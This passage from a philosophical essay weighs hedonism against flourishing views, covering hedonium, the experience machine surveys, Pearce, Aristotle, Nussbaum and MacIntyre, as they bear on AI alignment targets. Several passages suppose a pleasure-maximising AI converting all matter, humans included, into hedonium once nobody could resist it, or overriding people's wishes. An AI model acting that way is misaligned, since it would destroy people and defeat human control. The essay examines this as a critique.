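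The critic imagines repeatedly simulating two moments: a man about to propose to his girlfriend, and the same man hearing her say yes. This would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. The man feels all the joy of being accepted, but he never marries, and the girlfriend need not exist.

In another of the critic's cases, simulated people live whole lives, but alone. A simulated person who lives among others needs some mental picture of each of them, and people are far more complicated than trees and rocks. If 1,000 people all know one another, they need 999,000 such pictures (1,000 × 999), so simulating 1,000 separate Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, might take less computation. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since nobody in a large society knows everyone. If each person knew 150 others, the total would fall to 150,000, and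 the computation per person would stop growing as the society grew. But a system maximising pleasure would still include company only if it added more pleasure than the same computation could produce in other ways. A system that can design minds freely could also make the Crusoes content to be alone, or give them the warm feeling of company without simulating other people.

The densest pleasure might be that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. If so, the system would fill the universe with copies of that one experience. The critic thinks simulated happy lives could be very good but sees no reason to want such a universe.

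Nobody knows which of these would produce pleasure most efficiently, because that depends on undiscovered facts about computing and consciousness. A hedonist might therefore hope that the greatest total of pleasure will turn out to involve happy lives. The critic replies with an analogy to an economist who believes that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, is what fundamentally matters. A colleague describes a country where GDP soars while people's lives get worse. The economist says that this would never happen, because GDP and welfare always rise together, but he admits that raising GDP in such a country would be pointless. He has then conceded that GDP matters to him only as a sign of welfare, however reliable a sign it is. In the same way, anyone who agrees that maximising pleasure would be pointless if it produced only butterflies has conceded that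 pleasure is not all that matters.

The analogy seems sound, but it depends on that admission. A hedonist can refuse to make it and say that if the butterflies had the most pleasure, they would be the best outcome. She could also argue that pleasure and lives are more than correlated, because pleasure outside a life is impossible. In that case the butterfly and loop scenarios would be impossible too, so they would not test her values.

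### Whether pleasure needs a life

There is some reason to think that pleasure can exist only as part of a life. Perhaps only a being that is aware of its past and future, or that has beliefs and plans, can be conscious. Enjoyment also often seems to be about something, as the man's joy is about being accepted. The hedonism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether pleasure must be about something as an open question. If it must, a system could not produce the man's joy without some representation of a proposal and an answer.

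*Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours having researchers build some hedonium, which it describes as a mind reduced to the bare essentials for happy experience. Illusionists hold that consciousness has none of the special, private properties that many philosophers attribute to it, so being in pleasure is just being in a certain physical state. The essay says that some forms of hedonium could be very simple, but that nobody has yet worked out even a blueprint. It opposes filling the universe with hedonium at the expense of other sources of value.

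If pleasure does need a life, however, the system would build the life that met this requirement with the fewest resources. If pleasure needs memory, each mind would get the minimum amount of memory, and likewise for plans and beliefs. In the invented example, if the loop is ruled out, the system would choose the mind living alone. It would choose the community on these grounds only if pleasure were impossible without other people, and people can feel pleasure alone.

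Some hedonists have a more optimistic picture, in which the greatest pleasures are rich experiences and a mind's capacity for them grows faster than the resources it uses. They expect the best future to contain interconnected minds that keep growing, not isolated ones repeating a simple thrill. We can test this with a formula. Let a mind that uses r units of resources feel rᵃ units of pleasure, where a is greater than 1 if pleasure grows faster than resources and less than 1 if it grows more slowly. With 100 units to divide equally, the totals are:

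| | One mind | Ten minds | A hundred minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 1,000 | 316 | 100 |
| a = 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

If a mind's pleasure grows faster than the resources it uses, the best outcome is a single enormous mind. That mind may have a very rich mental life, which answers the worry about butterflies, but it would have nobody to talk to. Other minds would be worth building only if contact with them added enough pleasure to make up for dividing the resources. If pleasure grows more slowly than resources, the best outcome is a vast number of minds, each as small as a mind can be. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) considers this kind of case, in which each increase in pleasure requires more resources than the one before, and concludes that a maximiser might create mediocre experiences instead of ecstatic ones. If pleasure rose steeply with resources and then levelled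 off, the best size would be somewhere in between, but there is no particular reason to expect it to be the size of a human mind.

### Counting only pleasure within a life

A hedonist who does not want to rely on the facts about consciousness could make it part of her values that pleasure counts only when it belongs to something reasonably like a human life. The loop and the butterfly would then add nothing to the total, however few resources they take to produce, and a system with this aim would have to create lives.

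This reply does remove the worst outcomes, but it concedes a lot. If a minute of joy is valuable only within a life, even though it feels the same outside one, the life must add something that the feeling lacks. The obvious candidates are memory, plans and relationships, but hedonists deny that these are good in themselves. Rawlette cannot use this reply, because she identifies goodness with a felt quality, which is the same in both cases. The reply may also exclude animals such as mice, if pleasure counts only in beings with complicated beliefs and plans, and hedonists usually regard their concern for animals as a strength of their view.

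A better version starts from the idea that pleasure matters because it is good for someone. On this view, individuals are what fundamentally matter, and a single moment on a loop is not an individual. A hedonist can accept this limit on who can have well-being and still hold that well-being consists only of pleasure. But the view feels less natural for a hedonist than for an objective list theorist, because it is easy to believe that knowledge is good for a person and not for a database, but harder to believe that the same joy is good in a woman and worth nothing in a perfect copy of one moment of her life.

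She also has to say what a creature needs to count as someone. If feeling something is enough, the butterfly counts again, at least if the system lets it live for a while. If only beings like adult humans count, animals and infants are excluded. Wherever she draws the line, the system would still choose the solitary mind in the example over the member of the community, because both are individuals and the solitary one needs fewer resources per unit of pleasure. So this version can secure happy lives, but it can't ensure that they include other people.

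### Accepting hedonium

An entry on hedonium at LessWrong, an online forum, notes that some readers welcome the prospect, while others treat it as proof that happiness is not the only thing worth wanting. The essay *Hedonium is AI Alignment* suggests imagining a universe covered in devices that simulate an enlightened monk at the height of bliss, and calls directing AI to this end probably the most important goal there is.

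David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, usually calls hedonium "utilitronium". In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), he tries to explain why almost everyone else finds the idea unappealing. He suggests that people fear losing themselves, since undifferentiated bliss would not seem to be *their* bliss. Yet few people complain during sexual ecstasy that it is lasting too long or that they have lost their sense of self. Bostrom has also become more sympathetic to permanent bliss, or at least more patient with it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his later book *Deep Utopia* reports that he urges readers not to reject it reflexively.

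Those are fair warnings against relying on simple disgust. But wanting an experience to continue while having it is weak evidence that it is the best thing there could be, as the rats at the lever may show. By contrast, one meditator who learned to enter states of intense physical pleasure at will says that they become boring after about ten minutes, although the pleasure is as strong as before, and that he then feels like doing something less pleasant. A hedonist can answer that hedonium would include no boredom. This reply is consistent, but it means removing the capacity that led the meditator to do something else.

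The GDP analogy also doesn't count against someone who accepts hedonium, because if she thinks the butterflies would be the best outcome, she has not admitted that pleasure stands in for anything else. But she can no longer make her aim attractive by describing a future of happy friends and artists, because a system pursuing that aim may well replace them.

How much the widespread dislike of hedonium counts against hedonism depends on how far one trusts moral reactions in general. Sinhababu thinks that only introspection is reliable here, so he would give this dislike no weight. Someone who finds his argument inconclusive can reasonably take their own reaction to the butterflies as some evidence that hedonism is false.

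### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for "information-sensitive gradients" of intelligent bliss rather than utilitronium. The idea is that a mind learns and chooses by responding to what is better and worse, so its feelings need to vary, but none of them need to be bad. Suppose touching a hot stove has a valence of −10 and touching cool water +10. If engineers raised both by 50, the stove would be at +40 and the water at +60. The gap would still be 20, so a person would still have a reason to move her hand, but she would never be in pain. Pearce expects that even the low points of such lives could be better than the best moments people have today.

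Pearce thinks that directly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres is incompatible with intelligence, because a mind in uniform bliss has no differences in feeling to guide it. He adds that orgasmic bliss is not about anything, so beings inclined to spend all their time in it would tend to lose out to others. Intelligent bliss could last indefinitely, because those who enjoyed it could also look after the world.

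The future Pearce describes keeps much of what critics of hedonium want to keep, including personalities, memories and critical thought. But for a classical utilitarian, these are useful only while there is work for intelligence to do. An AI system could separate that work from the pleasure by using machines that feel nothing to maintain and guard the hedonium. Pearce's views make this division of labour easier to imagine, since he says in posts collected on HedWeb that digital AI cannot "wake up". If he is right, hedonium could not be software and would need some other physical form, but computers could still look after it.

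According to Pearce, classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all accessible matter and energy, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium. Self-replicating probes would spread the process at close to the speed of light, in what he calls a utilitronium shockwave. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, whose fundamental concern is ending suffering. He writes on HedWeb that his view has the advantage of not obliging a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to create more bliss. His support for gradients of bliss therefore does not show that a classical hedonist could be permanently satisfied with them.

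He also suggests a compromise, in which the shockwave spreads only outside the region where people or their descendants live. He supposes most of them would care no more about this than people today would care if a rock on the far side of the Moon became utilitronium. If the inhabited region used a millionth of all resources and produced a tenth as much pleasure per unit as utilitronium, sparing it would reduce the possible total by less than a millionth. A human utilitarian might gladly accept that loss for the sake of peace, or because she was not certain of her theory. But a system that aimed only to maximise the total would still lose some pleasure by sparing the region, so it would have no reason to do so once nobody could resist it.

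## Whether anything besides experience matters

Some hedonists accept hedonium and others hope for rich, happy lives, but all of them hold that only how a life feels from the inside can make it better or worse for the person living it. Nozick (1974) makes the best-known argument against this view in *The Experience Machine*. He imagines a machine that can give a person any experience she wants. Neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and comes out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

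Nozick thinks that most of us would refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. We want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the machine is neither brave nor cowardly, because she isn't any particular sort of person. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. The second reason seems overstated, because if the machine let her decide how to respond to a simulated fire, her decision would reveal something about her courage.

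He then imagines machines that fill these gaps. A transformation machine makes her the sort of person she would like to be, and a result machine produces any result in the world that she would have produced herself. He expects readers to remain dissatisfied because the machines would be living their lives for them. He suggests that people may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

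### From refusing to what is good for someone

One can set out the argument like this:

1. A person's experiences in the machine would be at least as good as her experiences outside it.
2. So if only experience mattered to her, she would have no reason to stay out.
3. She would stay out, even after setting aside her duties to others and any doubt that the machine works.
4. So something besides experience matters to her.
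5. So something besides experience is good for her.

Hedonism about well-being denies step 5, which does not follow from step 4. A man may care very much that people remember his name after he dies, but it doesn't follow that being remembered will do him any good. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the last step as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that contact with reality is valuable.

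Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989 and held that we desire contact with reality because it is important, and that its importance does not depend on our desiring it. He needs this claim because if getting what we want were what made our lives go well, people who want to enter the machine would be better off inside it.

Someone may refuse to plug into the experience machine for reasons other than their own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a hedonistic utilitarian could refuse so that she can persuade two other people to plug in, since that would produce more pleasure than plugging in herself.

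### Experiments with the machine

Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer in a 2010 study. He asked American undergraduates to imagine being told that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine. They could return to reality or stay connected and forget the conversation. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

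Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year philosophy and marketing students either Nozick's original offer or one of several variants. In one variant, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He must choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

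| Study | Situation | People asked | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, nothing said about real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in a machine, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger who has spent half his life in each | 77 | 45% |

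De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about a tenth of them swapped when offered a free trade. If they had chosen the item they liked better, about half would have swapped. Similarly, people might refuse Nozick's offer because it would take them away from the life they know, not because that life is real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation and adds that people may be averse to risk.

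De Brigard's groups were very small. In one, 13 of 24 students chose reality, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of about 35 to 72 per cent for the true share. He also didn't test Nozick's original offer on the same students. But Basil Smith put a similar reversed question to a more varied group from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in the closest of De Brigard's versions. So it seems that many people who would refuse to enter a machine would also refuse to leave one.

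This weakens Nozick's argument but does little to support hedonism. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's version does not remove status quo bias, since the machine is now the status quo. Half of De Brigard's students also turned down life as a rich artist in Monaco, which sounds more pleasant than student life. If they did so out of bias, their choice is not evidence for any theory of well-being. But loyalty to one's own life and the people in it may be reasonable. A woman who would not exchange her children for more entertaining ones is not making the same mistake as the students with the mugs. If De Brigard's students chose out of such loyalty, they valued something besides pleasure.

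Status quo bias also explains only part of the change in Weijers's results. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a later summary of his work, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 percentage points of the change to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to having participants choose for a stranger, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last revision deals with the status quo directly, and the evidence for its effect is not very strong. In a 2011 version of the survey, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past, and 48 per cent of 93 chose it for a stranger with an ordinary past. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

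Some people also refuse because they distrust the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer rejected something he had stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers attributed another tenth of the refusals to overactive imagination, including those of students who found the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair to some of them, because Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as a reason to refuse it. Philosophers do no better at following the instructions. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

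Choices made for a stranger are harder to interpret. Distance may make people more rational, as Weijers assumes. It may also make them settle for less, since people often want comfort for strangers and something more for those they love. A case from Nozick's later discussion suggests this. He describes someone who is very satisfied with life, but whose friends only pretend to admire his art, whose partner is unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, although it feels wonderful to the person living it. The case involves no machine to distrust and no familiar life to give up, so in some ways it is better evidence than the experience machine.

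### How much reality is worth to people

Rowland makes a more basic criticism of Weijers's survey. Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable than his real life, so people could choose it for him while believing that reality is also good for him, as long as they think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Someone who would give up reality only for at least 10 extra units of pleasure would refuse a machine that offers 5 more than reality but accept one that offers 20. A consistent hedonist would need no extra pleasure to give up reality, so a test of whether people are hedonists has to offer them a machine that is no more pleasant than reality.

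Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who were indifferent would also have split about evenly between the boxes.

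A bigger problem is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. Suppose a shop sells two identical coats at the same price, and one comes with a free lottery ticket. It makes sense to take the coat with the ticket, even if the ticket will almost certainly lose. Similarly, someone who thinks hedonism is very probably true should still choose the real life, in case she is wrong. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that people may prefer a real life because it does some good in the world, which makes it morally better but not necessarily better for the person living it. Rowland told people to ignore everyone else, but they may not have managed to. So his result shows that w is above zero for most people, but not that it is large.

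Some people do seem to give a lot of weight to things besides experience. In his 2018 slides, Weijers reports offering 140 Americans a machine with vastly more enjoyable experiences and no health problems, and 58 per cent refused. He then told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact forever, whichever world they chose. Refusals fell to 32 per cent. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But being left behind would also make real life lonely and much less pleasant, which gives a hedonist the same reason to switch. The people who still refused are more interesting, because they were giving up a great deal of pleasure without keeping anyone they loved.

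Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the experience machine with a pill in a 2018 study. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Distrust may partly explain the difference, since a pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes. But the pill also lets people feel better while still living with their family and seeing the world as it is, so the result is weak evidence of how people would trade reality for pleasure. It does suggest that many people object less to artificial pleasure than to being cut off from the world. The 47 per cent who refused the pill may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

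Taken together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Nozick assumed. Most people prefer reality when choosing it requires no sacrifice, and a substantial minority prefer it even when the sacrifice is large, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. We would not expect these results if everyone were a hedonist at heart, but they do not show that contact with reality matters more than pleasure.

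### Hedonism with adjustments

Some hedonists change the theory instead of disputing the evidence. Mill distinguished higher from lower pleasures in response to an older objection, that hedonism recommends the life of a contented animal. He thought it "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Nozick complains that nobody has formulated the distinction adequately.

Mill's distinction also does little to answer the experience machine objection, because the machine can supply the pleasure of reading Shakespeare as easily as the pleasure of a warm bath. A follower of Mill could reply that a pleasure is higher only when it comes from really using one's mind, but then something besides the feeling makes the pleasure better.

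The philosopher Fred Feldman openly allows that things besides experience can affect how much a pleasure is worth. He treats pleasure as basically an attitude of being pleased about something, such as the fact that one's daughter has come home. In one version of his theory, pleasure in something true is worth more than pleasure in something false. In another, pleasure is worth more when its object deserves it, so enjoying a beautiful painting counts for more than enjoying someone's humiliation.

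A simple version of the adjustment for truth multiplies the amount of a pleasure by k, which is 1 if the person is pleased about something true and a smaller number if they are pleased about something false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novelist gets 6 units of pleasure from her readers' real admiration and would get 10 from imaginary admiration in the machine. If k is 0.5 for false pleasures, the machine is worth 5 to her and reality is better. If k is 0.8, the machine is worth 8 and she should plug in. The theory can therefore explain why some people refuse and why a large enough gain in pleasure might change their minds.

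Feldman's view gives up the claim that only experience affects how well a life goes. On this view, two people could have the same experiences from birth to death, and one could be better off because her friends really liked her. Rawlette, who identifies goodness with a feeling, cannot accept this. Feldman still holds that nothing benefits a person unless she is pleased about it, which comes close to the hybrid view that friendship is good only for those who enjoy it.

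The adjustments would also do little to restrain an AI system that maximised the total. A mind could take endless pleasure in a truth as simple as one plus one equals two, or in a single beautiful proof, which deserves the pleasure. A system that could build such minds with few resources would fill the universe with them, and they would have no friends, just as pure hedonium has none.

### Why a hedonist would expect people to refuse

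Another reply leaves hedonism as it is and tries to explain why people would value reality even if only pleasure were good for them. Real friendships and achievements are usually the most reliable sources of pleasure, especially for people who care about them for their own sake. We would therefore learn to value them for themselves, and would keep doing so even in an imaginary case where they bring no extra pleasure. On this view, the refusal is an understandable error, like that of a miser who started saving money for what it could buy and now can't bear to spend it.

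In 2000, the philosopher Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism against Nozick's experience machine by arguing that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people who refuse the machine knowingly choose the less pleasant life, so pleasure cannot be all that motivates them. Silverstein can reply that a desire can originate in pleasure without being a desire for pleasure, as when a miser who first wanted money for the pleasure it brought comes to want money for its own sake. A weaker explanation for the refusals is that the thought of climbing into the tank is unpleasant. Nozick tells readers to ignore that brief distress, but they may not manage to, just as people put off going to the dentist when they know it would be good for them.

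Experiments cannot easily test the main version of this reply, because it predicts the same answers as the view that reality is valuable, including those Rowland found. We know the miser is making a mistake only because we already know that money is merely useful. To show that people who value friendship and achievement for their own sake make the same mistake, the hedonist needs an independent reason to think that these are merely useful, which requires arguments like Rawlette's and Sinhababu's. Explaining where these values came from is not enough, because, as with evolutionary debunking, someone could use the same kind of explanation against the value of pleasure.

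### Happiness pills and the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in his 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that experience is not all that matters in the long-term future. The futurist Gregory Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and also takes joy in it.

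He says much the same about love and freedom. He would care if powerful agents replaced people's loved ones with mindless imitations, or secretly arranged people's lives for them, even if nobody ever noticed. An AI system with happiness as its only goal would have no reason to avoid either.

Yudkowsky is describing what he wants the future to contain, so he needs only step 4 of the argument. That step is enough if the alignment target is people's own wishes, because a system that put everyone into experience machines would override a great many people's wishes. But someone who wants the system to do what is actually best can agree that Yudkowsky doesn't want the pills and still say that he would be better off taking them.

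Even people who would enter the machine have not chosen hedonium. Nozick's machine offers a varied inner life, in which a woman seems to write a novel and fall in love, and Weijers's version includes setbacks and grief. People who choose it may care how their experiences fit together, like someone who prefers the friendship to the repeated warm bath. Nozick later asks readers to imagine two lives with the same total happiness, one getting steadily happier and the other steadily less happy. Most people would prefer the first, and he thinks they would accept a somewhat smaller total to get it.

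At most, the experience machine shows that something besides experience matters, but not what, because people can refuse to plug in for different reasons. One person wants to write a real novel, another would not leave her brother, and a third hates the idea of being deceived. By 1989, Nozick himself was putting more weight on choosing freely and on sharing a world with other people. He considered a machine that gives everyone matching parts of the same illusion, and found it less objectionable than a solitary one, but still objectionable. A future designed to keep people's beliefs true might look very different from one designed to keep people together, and refusing to plug in does not establish which is preferable.

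## Rational agency and community as parts of flourishing

Philosophers who write about flourishing think that things besides experience matter, mainly acting for reasons and living with others. They usually count pleasure as part of a good life too, but they disagree with hedonists about whether the rest of that life is good only as a means to pleasure.

### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, asks what people want for its own sake and never for the sake of anything else. Everyone agrees to call it eudaimonia, which translators render as "happiness" or "flourishing", but people disagree about what it consists in. Many say pleasure, and others say honour or wealth. Aristotle tries to make progress by asking what human beings characteristically do:

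1. If something has a function, or characteristic activity, its good lies in performing that activity well. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, lies in playing well.
2. Carpenters have a function, and so do eyes and hands, so it would be strange if human beings as such had none.
3. The human function must be something that other living things do not share. This rules out nutrition and growth, which plants have too, and perception, which horses and oxen have.
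4. What remains is an active life guided by reason, which includes both thinking and following what reason recommends.
5. To perform an activity well is to perform it with the excellence, or virtue, that suits it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Aristotle concludes that happiness requires activity because someone could have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and Aristotle thinks nobody would seriously call that man happy.

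Step 2 is weak. A carpenter has a function because people want things made of wood, and an eye has one because the body needs to see. Neither fact suggests that a whole human being has a function. The argument also moves from what makes someone good *as* something to what is good *for* them. Playing well makes a woman a good flute-player, but it might ruin her health. Similarly, reasoning well could make her an admirable human being without making her better off, and a hedonist about well-being can accept that. So the function argument does not refute hedonism, and is more useful as a statement of the rival view.

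Nothing in the six steps mentions other people. Aristotle brings them in when he says that the highest good must be self-sufficient, meaning that it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. He means sufficient for a person together with parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, because "man is born for citizenship". But he later argues that the best activity is contemplation, which a wise man can do alone. An AI system that promoted only contemplation might fill the world with solitary thinkers, so the case for community has to come from elsewhere in his work.

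### Pleasure as the completion of activity

In Book X, Aristotle rejects both the view that pleasure is the good and the view that it is thoroughly bad. He holds that pleasure completes an activity. When someone with good eyesight looks at something beautiful, her seeing goes as well as it can, and pleasure comes with it, like the bloom on people in the prime of youth. It is hard to say exactly what he means by "completes", and *Aristotle on pleasure and energeia* (2020) calls this claim his most controversial about how pleasure relates to activity. But he clearly does not think of pleasure as a separate product of the activity, as a ship is of shipbuilding.

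Aristotle's evidence comes from everyday observation. People who enjoy geometry get better at it. A man who loves the flute loses the thread of an argument when he overhears someone playing, and theatre audiences eat the most sweets when the acting is poor. Aristotle concludes that pleasures differ in kind and that each takes its value from its activity, so pleasure in a bad activity is bad. But the observations show only that pleasures compete for attention, which they could do even if they could all be measured on one scale.

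Aristotle also says that pleasure does not arise without activity. If so, nobody could produce the pleasure of geometry unless someone was doing geometry. But a system could still fill the universe with whichever activity gave the most pleasure for the fewest resources, even if that was sipping nectar. To rule this out, Aristotle needs the further claim that some activities are worth more than others. He leaves open whether people choose life for the sake of pleasure or pleasure for the sake of life, because the two seem inseparable. Someone designing new minds might be able to separate them, and would then have to answer the question.

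### Friends and fellow citizens

In Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a happy person needs friends, even though it may seem that he already has everything he needs. His arguments vary in strength. Two of them are that staying active for long is hard alone and that good company trains people in virtue. A hedonist could accept both, because they rest on the usefulness of friends, and a designer could make friends unnecessary by building minds that never tire and need no training. Aristotle also says that a good person will want people he can benefit, and that benefiting friends is nobler than benefiting strangers. This argument is stronger, because generosity requires someone to receive it.

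His most ambitious argument has these steps:

1. For a human being, living consists in perceiving and thinking.
2. A good person enjoys being aware of his own life, because that life is good.
3. A friend is "another self", so the friend's life is desirable to him in almost the same way as his own.
4. So he needs to be aware of his friend's life as well.
5. He can be aware of it by living with his friend, which for human beings means sharing in discussion and thought. Cattle live together only by feeding in the same place.

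The argument depends mostly on step 3. If that step only describes how friends feel about each other, it shows that people with friends care about them, but leaves open whether someone without friends is missing anything. A hedonist can also cite step 2 and say the benefit is the enjoyment. The conclusion is more persuasive than the argument for it. When two people work out a problem in conversation, each responds to what the other has just said, and neither could do their half alone.

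Aristotle, in *Politics*, makes a similar case for political life. Households join into villages and villages into a city-state, which forms to meet the bare needs of life but continues for the sake of a good life. He thinks human beings are more political than bees because humans can speak. Other animals use their voices to signal pleasure and pain, while people can use speech to discuss what is useful and what is just. He thinks a shared sense of such things is what makes a household or a city. Minds that registered only pleasure and pain would have no community in this sense.

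Aristotle adds that anyone who has no need of society must be either a beast or a god. This limits what his arguments show about artificial minds. If a system built solitary minds that were content to be alone, they would be more like Aristotle's gods than like lonely human beings. Even if human beings need one another, it remains an open question whether a world full of beings without that need would be worse.

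### Capabilities

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, develops a modern view influenced by Aristotle. She asks what each person is able to do and to be. For her, a capability is a real opportunity, which requires both a developed ability and circumstances in which the person can use it. People who have learned to think critically about politics but live under censorship have the ability without the circumstances. She borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither eats, but only the person who is fasting could choose to. Even if they felt equally hungry, Nussbaum would say that the starving person lacked something important.

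Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Pleasure comes under senses, imagination and thought, which includes the ability to have pleasurable experiences and avoid useless pain. Practical reason is the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to live. Affiliation is the ability to live with others, show concern for them, and be respected by them as an equal.

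Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because they organise the other eight capabilities on her list. A government that fed its citizens well but gave them no say in what they ate or with whom would be treating them like infants. She also describes decent work as involving both the use of practical reason and relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

The ten capabilities differ in quality, so a large amount of one cannot make up for the lack of another. If a state suppresses a woman's religion, she has a complaint against it even if she is comfortable and secure in every other way. Under the hedonistic formula, enough extra comfort would make up for the loss.

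Nussbaum offers the list as the minimum that a just government owes each citizen, not as a complete theory of well-being. She avoids a comprehensive account of value so that people with different religions and philosophies can accept the list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Sen and others argue that no list is complete, because people should always be able to revise it. A hedonist might endorse Nussbaum's list as good policy, but she disagrees with hedonism in claiming that freedom has value in itself, apart from the best use anyone could make of it.

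### Practices and the child who learns chess

Alasdair MacIntyre puts more weight on what people do together. He defines a practice as a complex, cooperative, socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain what he calls internal goods, and over time they extend both their skill and their idea of the activity's purpose. A portrait painter may also gain money and fame, which MacIntyre calls external goods because there are other ways to get them. An internal good, such as learning how a painted face can reveal a character, comes only from painting, and people need some experience of painting to recognise it.

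MacIntyre, in *After Virtue*, illustrates this with an intelligent seven-year-old who doesn't particularly want to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers her 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. Propel Matters' *macintyre on practices and education* (2015) explains that as long as the child plays only for candy, she has no reason not to cheat. If she would win one game in five honestly and every game by cheating, honest play earns her an average of 60 cents' worth of candy a week, and cheating earns her a dollar's worth. MacIntyre hopes that she will come to value the analytical skill and imagination that chess calls for. Once she does, cheating defeats her purpose, because moving a piece while the adult looks away isn't playing well.

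An AI system that maximises pleasure values chess only as a way to produce pleasure, just as the child values it only as a way to get candy. If the system could produce the same pleasure with fewer resources and no chess, it would have as much reason to do so as the child has to cheat.

A hedonist may answer that the internal good of chess is the special pleasure of playing well. But a keen player usually enjoys a game because she believes she is playing well, and if she learned that her opponent had been letting her win, she would be disappointed despite the pleasure she had felt. This is good evidence that she values playing well, but not that playing well is good for her.

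People can also take part in an activity without sharing in its internal goods. *Moral education at work* extends the chess example to jobs, and argues that someone who works solely for pay does not engage in the work as a practice, even if the work meets every part of MacIntyre's definition of one. So a future in which many people play chess and paint might still lack the internal goods MacIntyre cares about.

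The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes MacIntyre's larger project as renewing moral agency through small communities that form people's characters. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he argues that people learn to reason for themselves only through years of depending on others. This makes community a cause of agency, so a system that could build fully formed reasoners would not need community to produce them. His account of practices gives a better reason to value community, since people cannot debate or play in an orchestra alone, however they learned to think.

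### Grietzer's dilemma about agency

Peli Grietzer adopts MacIntyre's idea of a practice in *After Orthogonality*, an essay on AI alignment in The Gradient. He claims that most people concerned with alignment, apart from hedonistic utilitarians, want a future of "persons living good lives and forming good communities". He argues that such flourishing is itself a rational activity, in which people reflect on and revise what they do, and act in ways others can understand. Acting this way is both part of their flourishing and a cause of it.

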